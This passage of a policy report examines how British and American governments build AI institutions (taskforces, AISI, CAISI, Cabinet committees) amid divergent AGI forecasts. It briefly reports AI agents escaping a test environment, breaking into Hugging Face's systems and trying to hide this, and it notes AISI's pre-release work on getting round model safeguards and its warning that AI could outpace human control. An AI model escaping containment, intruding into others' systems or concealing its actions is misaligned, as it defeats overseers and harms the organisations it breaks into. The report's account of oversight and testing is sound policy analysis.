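# Government Institutions for AI Policy and Planning under Uncertain Timelines

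## What governments are planning for and what they can build

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is government work to understand AI systems, make rules for them and prepare for their effects. Much of it now concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Since 2023 governments have appointed AI ministers, opened institutes that test models, and proposed or passed laws, without knowing when the systems that worry them most will exist. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability distribution. As of late 2026, well-informed people's timelines range from 2027 to the middle of the century.

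That spread makes it hard to design an institution. If the date is 2027, a government will have to manage with the people and powers it already has, plus whatever it can add in a few months. If the date is 2050, it has time to legislate properly, but the resulting body must survive several changes of government before its main work begins.

### How far the forecasts differ

One of the shortest forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario "AI 2027". On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave forecasts for two milestones. The whole group thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027. SAR is roughly AI so good at research that a company would rather have only the AI than only the best human researchers in the world. The group puts the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which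 beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Their forecast therefore relies heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group's methods also give different dates. Its full model, fitted only to the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027 for SAR, while an extrapolation from how much faster staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028.

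Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts a less demanding milestone. His "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg gives minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028 and puts full AGI three to six years later.

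Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, has a median forecast of 2040 for what the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls "full automation". In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came down to the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", in which AI progress speeds up sharply even though the stock of computer chips and most of the data stay fixed. Better AI might find ways to use those resources more efficiently, which would produce better AI researchers, which would find further savings. Many rounds of this could fit years of progress into months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agreed that the difference is not enormous and that society needs a plan at either figure.

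*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey, gives the latest dates. It surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) between April 20 and May 11. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. Because the experts' 2050 date is conditional, multiplying their two figures gives only about a 40%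 chance by 2050.

These are dates for different events. SAR could exist inside one company's data centres before any hospital or tax office works differently. The survey counts AGI as having arrived only when it is on sale at an acceptable price, can do every desk job, and has convinced a majority of an expert panel. Someone could therefore consistently expect SAR several years before the survey's AGI. Security agencies and model testers need to be ready for SAR, whereas a labour ministry has more reason to watch the survey's milestone. Definitions do not explain the whole gap, because Erdil and Kokotajlo gave different odds on the same event over the same period.

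Some forecasters also changed their minds quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, the automation of a leading company's software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028, only three months after the previous forecast. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. The group revised its forecast again in November, and it now believes that an acceleration is under way to which even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance. Erdil's dates have moved too. In a 2025 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil defended an estimate of about 30 years until AI can do everything a remote worker can.

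Officials have also seen their own assumptions become outdated. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2025 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that it now expected this "already next year".

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. A ministry should therefore not adopt the expert median as the cautious choice, though the result does not refute a median of 2050, because 18 months of near-term predictions cannot settle when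 AI will manage the last and hardest tasks. One of those company leaders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke as a private citizen to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, and gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

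### The forms a government can choose from

State capacity is a government's ability to understand a problem, decide what to do and carry the decision out. A government that wants more of it for AI can choose from five common forms of institution. The set-up times below are rough orders of magnitude and vary by country.

| Form | What it can do | Time to set up | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Argue for AI policy in cabinet, set priorities, win money | A day to appoint, months to gain a working staff | A reshuffle or a new head of government |
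| Coordinating council | Bring departments together, share information, settle disputes | Weeks | The leader dissolves it, or simply stops calling meetings |
| Temporary taskforce | Do one defined job, often with outside recruits and direct access to the leader | Weeks to a few months | Its job or its term runs out, or a permanent body absorbs it |
| Technical institute | Test models, develop methods, advise; it usually needs companies' consent to see unreleased models | Months to open, a year or two to reach full strength | A ministerial decision or a budget cut |
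| Regulator with statutory powers | Demand documents, inspect, fine, block a product | Several years, including the passage of a law | Normally a new law, though a small budget can cripple it sooner |

Statutory powers are powers that a legislature grants by passing a law. The other four forms are quicker to set up because they can work without such powers.

Britain has the best-documented record of how long a government body can exist in law before it functions in practice. A prime minister can create a whole department essentially in a day, Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, explained in Government News' *UK report warns against rushed restructures*. This requires only an order transferring functions from one minister to another. Setting up working offices takes longer. In UKAuthority's *Don't meddle with the machine, incoming governments warned*, a civil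 servant recalled that staff at one new department started in the wrong buildings without computers, while messengers brought in bits of paper. The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* put the direct cost of a new department at £15 million or more, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity. An earlier study by the institute and the London School of Economics, based on 34 interviews with senior officials, advisers and academics, found that hasty changes can cause up to two years of disruption.

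A prime minister can create or abolish a department in a day. Rishi Sunak created a department for science and technology in 2023 as part of a wider reorganisation. The Institute for Government expected the reorganisation to take years to implement and possibly cost over £100 million (Forrest, *Rishi Sunak's Whitehall shake-up could cost over £100m, says think tank*). Andy Burnham's government abolished the department in its first week, in July 2026, and announced an AI taskforce and a Cabinet-level minister for AI.

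Patrick Diamond and Vijay Luthra discuss changes to the machinery of government (MoG), the division of work among ministers, departments and agencies, in Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham's approach*. They argue that the department Britain set up to manage its exit from the EU struggled because an ordinary department can never direct its equals, so anything that affects the whole of government has to be run from the centre. AI affects the whole of government. By that reasoning, a coordinating council is worth little unless the head of government, or someone with that person's visible backing, chairs it, and an AI minister is worth little without a place near the centre.

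A technical institute can check what companies say about their own models, an ability that rank alone does not give a government body. Negele and colleagues observe that European policy makers often rely on outside sources for this, since the continent has no leading frontier company. They single out Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) for its substantial analytical capacity, which other European states have only begun to build. But an institute's findings are not binding, so another body must have the power to act if the institute discovers that a model is dangerous.

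That power makes a regulator slow to create. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later.

Agencies created through the slower process of legislation tend to last longer. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, traced 426 US federal agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 of them, or 59%, had been terminated by the end of 1997. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, location and function, even if its staff and some of its duties moved elsewhere. Among agencies that had survived to a given age, those created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action. The risk of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president who founded the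 agency. It more than tripled when one party had full control at an agency's creation and the other party later took full control.

Lewis's figures need care when applied to AI bodies, because they leave out advisory commissions and research institutions, so they exclude most councils and technical institutes. They do include a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on new technology from 1972. Although it was established by statute, it closed in 1995 after a new majority in Congress cut off its funding. The rules for reorganising government also differ between countries. Since 1984, US presidents have only been able to propose agency reorganisations, which Congress must then enact, according to an explainer at Bunk, a history website. A British prime minister can reorganise departments without an act of Parliament.

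### Emergency measures, institution building and lead time

On March 13, 2019, three days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every aircraft of that type in the country. This was an emergency measure, an action that takes effect within weeks or months, or in this case immediately, usually under existing powers. The FAA had the authority to give the order only because of earlier institution building, the slower work of creating staff, expertise, legal powers and habits that outlast one crisis or one government. Congress had created the agency by statute in 1958, and later governments had kept funding its engineers, inspectors and routines. Institution building does not guarantee good decisions, and the same agency had earlier certified the aircraft as safe.

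Lead time is the time from deciding to create an institution or measure until it can do its job, even if it is formally established sooner. For a testing institute, this includes hiring people AI companies also want, buying computing power and negotiating access to models. For a regulator, it includes drafting legislation, getting it through parliament, waiting out any grace period and probably dealing with the first court challenge.

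A body that takes L years to build will be ready for an event T years away only if L is smaller than T, and forecasts give the odds of that. Suppose that in December 2026 a government starts a taskforce that needs three months and a regulator that needs four years. On almost any of the forecasts above, the taskforce is working before AI outperforms top experts across the board. The forecasts differ on the regulator, which would open in late 2030. On the survey's median dates, that leaves years to spare. On the AI Futures Project's numbers, there is a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will have arrived at least three years before the regulator opens.

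So a forecast changes the decision only where the disputed dates fall inside the lead time. This is one reason for officials to know the lead times of the available measures better than the latest median forecast. Lead times are also more stable than forecasts. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in a single quarter, while the time needed to pass a law hardly changed. Governments can also shorten lead times, for example by legislating for a power before they need it or by keeping a small expert team that can grow, but they have much less control over when a company's model crosses a threshold.

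A late regulator is still worth having, because powerful systems will need supervision long after they first appear. Building early also carries risk, and Negele and colleagues count premature investment among the mistakes that could be very damaging. A government needs to consider lead times when it divides its budget between preparing for early and late arrival of these systems, but lead times alone cannot determine the split.

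The institutions that governments can set up quickly are also easier to abolish. A taskforce or a minister could be in place in time if advanced AI arrives in 2027, but if it arrives in 2040, a later government may well have scrapped both by then. A regulator created by statute is more likely to last until 2040, but it has almost no chance of being ready by 2027.

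## The United Kingdom: from taskforce to Cabinet committee

Between April 2023 and November 2026, British governments set up four of the five common forms of institution: two temporary taskforces, a technical institute, an AI minister and a coordinating council (a Cabinet committee). They did not create a regulator with statutory powers over frontier AI, and for much of 2026 Parliament and ministers argued about whether to create one.

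| Date | Body | Money | Main task | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million to start | Build British capability in large AI models and make them safe | Prime Minister and technology secretary |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | About £66 million a year by 2025 | Test frontier models | Science department |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute (AISI), the same body renamed | No new money with the new name | Test frontier models, with more weight on security and crime | Science department |
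| July 2026 | AISI, moved to the centre | £120 million in the October 2026 Budget package | As before | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
| July 2026 | Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | None announced | AI strategy, growth, AI in public services | Cabinet Secretary and AI minister; its chair reports to the Prime Minister |
| November 2026 | AI Cabinet committee | None announced | Decisions on AI across government | The Prime Minister chairs it |

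### From a taskforce to an institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce on April 24, 2023. Foundation models are large AI models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June and reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce was initially meant to help Britain build and use these models and to make them safe, but safety soon became its main focus. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. On November 2, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute as its permanent successor.

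The institute became part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created that February. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes it as the world's first state-sponsored organisation focused on the safety of advanced AI. Its main job is to test new models before and after their release.

The government took about six months to go from announcing a taskforce to opening an institute. It could move this fast because it did not need a new law. The staff were civil servants, the money came from a departmental budget and the AI companies cooperated by choice. Because no law created it, the institute started without legal powers, and it still has none three years later.

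Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the team's longstanding focus on AI that helps people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He said bias and freedom of speech were matters for other parts of the department. The practical changes were modest, consisting of a new criminal misuse team to work jointly with the Home Office and closer ties with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Kyle also recognised the less conventional risk that the models themselves might be dangerous, as well as the people misusing them. The institute's most important warning so far, in November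 2026, concerned that risk.

A Conservative government founded AISI, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it. It has fared better than one would expect of a body without a statute, judging by Lewis's figures for American agencies, but it has existed for only three years.

### July 2026: AI moves to the centre

Andy Burnham's government scrapped the science department in July 2026. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. AI policy and AISI went to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new grouping of Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), published on July 24, set out the new arrangements. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister in the old department, became AI minister, with the right to attend Cabinet but not full membership.

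The announcement also launched a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the COVID-19 pandemic and, until that month, science minister. Ministers took the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce as a model of what a unit clearly accountable to the Prime Minister can do. The new taskforce directs and carries out the government's AI strategy, with a remit to transform public services and promote economic growth. Sunak's first taskforce had started with a similar economic purpose before it turned to safety. In 2026 a separate body, AISI, does the safety testing.

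It is debatable whether the taskforce has clear accountability, because many senior people share responsibility for one small unit. Narayan leads it and Vallance chairs it. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, but Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister. The unit sits with the First Secretary of State, Louise Haigh. The Cabinet Office announced no budget, headcount or end date, and running a national AI strategy has no obvious finishing point.

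Still, the move gives the AI minister the place near the centre that Diamond and Luthra's argument calls for.

### What the science department cost

The science department existed from February 2023 to July 2026, a little under three and a half years. The Institute for Government's estimates suggest that setting it up could have required about £49 million in direct costs and lost productivity, or about £14 million for each year the department lasted. In the institute's worst case, the disruption would have lasted two years, close to 60% of the department's existence.

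Closing the department would also cost money, because staff need new managers, IT systems, budgets and sometimes pay scales. The estimates above are for creating departments. A merger may well be cheaper, because it needs no new headquarters. If it cost as much, creating and closing the department would come to nearly £100 million in total, which is small compared with the £1.6 billion the government has committed to British AI companies and AI hardware.

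The lost time may matter more. In the worst case, the disruption would last two years, from July 2026 to July 2028, and cover all of 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human researchers. On the shortest forecasts, the government would most need its AI staff just after reorganising them.

AISI probably suffered less than this because it moved as a unit and kept working, though there were some signs of friction. On September 7 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed until that week. At the end of November AISI's website still described it as part of the department that had closed four months earlier. Parliamentary oversight has also become more complicated, because the committee that has pressed AISI hardest is responsible for examining the business department, while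 AISI now answers to the Prime Minister's office.

### How AISI hires and gets access to models

AISI competes for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world. It had about 30 technical staff in mid-2024 and more than 100 a year later. Standard civil service pay would not have attracted them, so AISI adds a technical allowance. Its advertisements in 2025 offered up to about £145,000 for the most senior researchers, roughly double the basic salary for the grade but much less than a frontier company pays. AISI also offers public service, access to several companies' models, and the chance to brief ministers, which companies cannot. Its first leaders and advisers came largely from outside the civil service. De Zoete, who now runs it with Nate Burnikell, had been Sunak's adviser on AI.

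AISI depends on companies to let it test their models. A company that agrees gives AISI's researchers access to a model before release, often for a limited period. The researchers measure how much the model could help with, for example, a cyber-attack or a biological weapon, and try to break through the safeguards that should make it refuse. AISI gives its findings to the company, which decides what to fix and when to release the model. The government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of them is legally binding.

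This has worked unevenly. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 the Commons science committee found AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was meant to be its focus. The MPs asked the next government to name any companies that had refused, since those companies had agreed to such testing at Bletchley Park. Access looked much better by June 2026, when a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Three months later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from AISI. No law required the company to share it. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

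### The argument over a power to delay releases

AISI is a research team inside government with no statutory basis, so it can warn a company or a minister but cannot delay a release. No minister has a general power to stop the release of a frontier model either. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a release if AISI judged that a model posed a serious risk of helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government believed in regulating AI "at the point of use", and pointed to sector-specific laws. Under that approach, a medical regulator deals with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks. The approach fits poorly with the case in the question, where the harm could begin as soon as criminals have the model.

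The clearest call for a statutory power to block launches came in the House of Lords on June 16, days after the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable. According to Hansard's record of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer said that AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before launch, including weaknesses that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked the government to accept that voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient" for models this capable, and to let AISI delay or prevent dangerous launches in Britain by law.

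The minister did not dispute the account. She said that AISI had tested the models, that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators on how to protect themselves, and that basic security measures would counter much of the models' effect. On regulation, she repeated that sector regulators were best placed to understand the risks in their own fields. To another peer, she stressed AISI's "great relationships" with developers.

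AISI's relationships with companies are probably the best argument for the ministers' position. A company may show its unfinished models more freely to a friendly laboratory than to a body that could block a launch worth billions. Parliament could partly address this by keeping AISI as a testing institute and giving a minister or a separate regulator the power to stop a release, but companies would know that AISI's findings went to whoever held that power. But voluntary access is least dependable in the cases that matter most, when a company is in a hurry or expects a bad result.

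Jurisdiction is a harder problem for either side. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. A British order could keep a model off the British market but could not stop its use elsewhere. It would achieve even less against an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run once the developer publishes it.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that July. By October 2026 it had introduced no bill to do this, as Rough points out. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used this power by October either, and it was not designed for a dispute over whether a frontier model should be released.

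Pressure for a law grew after a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. In one, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. The government responded by announcing an incident response capability for AI agents. In a September 4 letter on the UK Parliament website, the chair of the Commons science committee asked whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

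Two committees have since given their own answers to that question. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on September 14, examined AI systems from their design to the difficulty of getting redress when they cause harm, and found gaps in protection and a fragmented system of regulators. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee called for a new AI law and an oversight body with real powers, covering the entire supply chain.

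The other committee concentrated on frontier AI. Its inquiry opened in October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who explained why they had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, identified ten gaps in the British system. They include:

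- no statutory power to get access to models
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- too few controls on how companies use models internally before release
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt deployment

The MPs recommended measures for each gap. They also wanted a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. They asked the government for a strategy explaining how the laws would fit together. They praised AISI's work but said that goodwill could not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

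These recommendations do not bind the government, but ministers' language has shifted. In January Narayan defended regulation at the point of use. On September 23 Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which allows for a law but does not commit the government to one.

### The last days of November 2026

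On Friday, November 27, attackers hit the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and many welfare benefits. Officials followed a rehearsed plan and took services offline. Payments continued, but claimants could not make or update claims online. Three days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, that there was no evidence so far that the attackers had taken personal data. *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (Liaison Committee, 2026) records him "confirming" that AI had enabled the attack. The basis was the speed and nature of the activity, and the investigation had only just started.

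Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. The rise is striking, but Burnham gave no totals, and people report more such attacks once they know to look for them.

On Saturday Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their own research. A four-page letter from AISI, dated Sunday, November 29, then reached Downing Street. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. De Zoete and Burnikell called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement.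 They believed, while saying they "remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

The next day, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a background paper, *Technical primer*, explaining the feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research, which in turn produces better AI. AI systems already write and run code, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. If the loop speeds up, new abilities could arrive faster than anyone can measure them or develop safeguards, but AISI also sees reasons why progress could slow. It was more definite about existing safeguards, saying that current methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to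 The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Some of the uncertainty disappeared as the message moved up through government. Burnham read the hedged sentences aloud to the MPs, then said recursive self-improvement appeared to have come "a lot closer in recent months". In the press statement that afternoon, Burnham said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". In the passages Burnham quoted, AISI had described a possibility without putting a date on it. A government can reasonably act on such a possibility because the harm could be very large, but officials who plan from the press statement might think AISI is more confident than it is.

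*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced most of the government's response. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. It can therefore settle disputes between departments in a way the taskforce cannot. Burnham also ordered an urgent investigation into the attack, an expert-led DWP review of the attack's lessons for other departments, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

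Burnham also proposed an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will try to negotiate during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. It would rest on four principles. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check whether developers are managing the risks, and Burnham suggested to the MPs that these experts might work inside the companies. Finally, AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

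Byrne, whose committee had reported two weeks earlier, welcomed the principles and asked whether the companies would accept them. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies were themselves worried about the pace and had said that intervention was needed, but he did not say that any company had accepted the principles. The principles and the committee's ten gaps both cover incident reporting and independent checks, but the principles do not specify who could legally order a company to stop.

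### Emergency measures and institution building

The government's actions around the end of November can be sorted by how soon they could take effect and whether they would leave anything lasting.

| Measure | When it can take effect | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Taking DWP services offline | At once | Emergency measure |
| Investigation of the attack and two cyber reviews | Weeks to months | Emergency measures |
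| Asking companies for openness and offering AISI's testing | At once, if companies agree | Emergency measure without legal force |
| AI Cabinet committee | Weeks | Institution building, easily undone |
| £500 million in the Budget | Months to years | Institution building |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | After Parliament passes it and the rules take effect | Institution building |
| Manchester Compact | 2027 at the earliest | Institution building between countries |

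HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) announced the £500 million on October 28, a month before the attack and AISI's letter. The money is for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reported £120 million for AISI, nearly two years' spending at its 2025 rate, and £165 million for biosecurity. Because ministers had decided on the money before the crisis, AISI could begin recruiting sooner.

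DWP officials had already rehearsed their plan, which made the emergency measure possible. Earlier preparation had also made the FAA's 2019 grounding order possible.

The cyber security bill is an example of the slower route. The government announced it in July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025, and a year later Parliament had not passed it. It would set tougher rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, bring in data centres and IT providers, and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It does not yet clearly cover government services like the one the attackers hit. Ministers plan an amendment that would commit them only to reviewing whether the bill should cover such services.

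The Cabinet committee is harder to classify. It has more weight than most coordinating bodies because Burnham chairs it, but a successor could abolish it at once. It will count as institution building only if departments get into the habit of following its decisions.

The measures that have immediate practical effect all deal with cyber-attacks. The danger described in AISI's letter was that AI development could outrun human control, and for the moment the government could respond only by talking to companies and offering to test their models. The compact might help, particularly since the G20 includes both the United States and China, but it depends on governments agreeing and then getting companies to comply. A British AI bill introduced early in 2027 would not become law before 2028 if it moved no faster than the cyber security bill.

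## The United States: a testing centre without legal powers

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. CAISI tests frontier models when their developers agree. It has no more legal power than AISI and much less money, even though most leading developers are American. Between April and July 2026 it went through two directors, and in June the administration told it to stop publishing its evaluations. Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would give federal testing a firmer basis, but none has passed.

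### Two new names in sixteen months

President Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. In August 2024 the institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its future became uncertain when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and it had no part in the AI summit in Paris the following month. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the name that officials then had in mind. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would instead become CAISI, a name that dropped the word "safety".

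Much of the institute's work continued under the new name. CAISI stayed within NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed this as a continuation of the institute's core mission. But Lutnick shifted the mandate towards national security and foreign AI systems, and told CAISI to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments. A week before the announcement, he had promised a place where someone could check whether a model was safe, adding that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

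The second change began in late September 2026, when Trump renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). By mid-October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026). The duties listed on NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, closely match the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". Many people who follow the centre still call it CAISI.

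### Testing by agreement

CAISI's voluntary agreements work much like AISI's. Companies give access to their models and get feedback in return. The tests are unclassified and focus on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", such as models helping with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

Good tests take a lot of work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains that a model's performance depends increasingly on its scaffolding, the software and tools around it, so testers must try different set-ups to find out the most it can do. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly or by brute force, and whether it failed only because the question was flawed.

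CAISI does not need an agreement to test open-weight models, and it has published evaluations of several Chinese ones, including models from DeepSeek.

No law obliges a company or another federal agency to act on CAISI's test results. In June 2026, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision. AISI's testing of American models has been more visible. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, so the documents do not show that its testers did worse.

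### About $15 million a year, part of it a loan

CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress appropriated up to $10 million of this. The rest was half of a $10 million loan that CAISI spread over 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology.

AISI has almost six times as much funding as CAISI and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's because it counts only CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million, in line with the £66 million a year it had by 2025. October's British Budget will probably widen the funding gap.

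The Institute for Progress estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power. The estimate is based on a salary of $195,200, which is close to the top of what AISI offered its senior researchers in 2025, so CAISI's main disadvantage is that it can afford fewer people than AISI.

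The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI a long list of tasks, from developing tests and monitoring foreign models to shaping international standards. The think tank estimated that doing all of them would cost at least $84 million a year. A minimal version would cost $26 million, slightly less than the $27 million the president requested for 2027. But officials prepared that request before Mythos and GPT-5.5 showed how far AI's hacking ability had advanced.

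The $84 million estimate, which starts from tasks and salaries, is a better guide than the same analysis's comparison with Britain. CAISI would have $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does, but a larger budget does not make testing a model ten times as expensive.

### Directors, agreements and the halt to publishing

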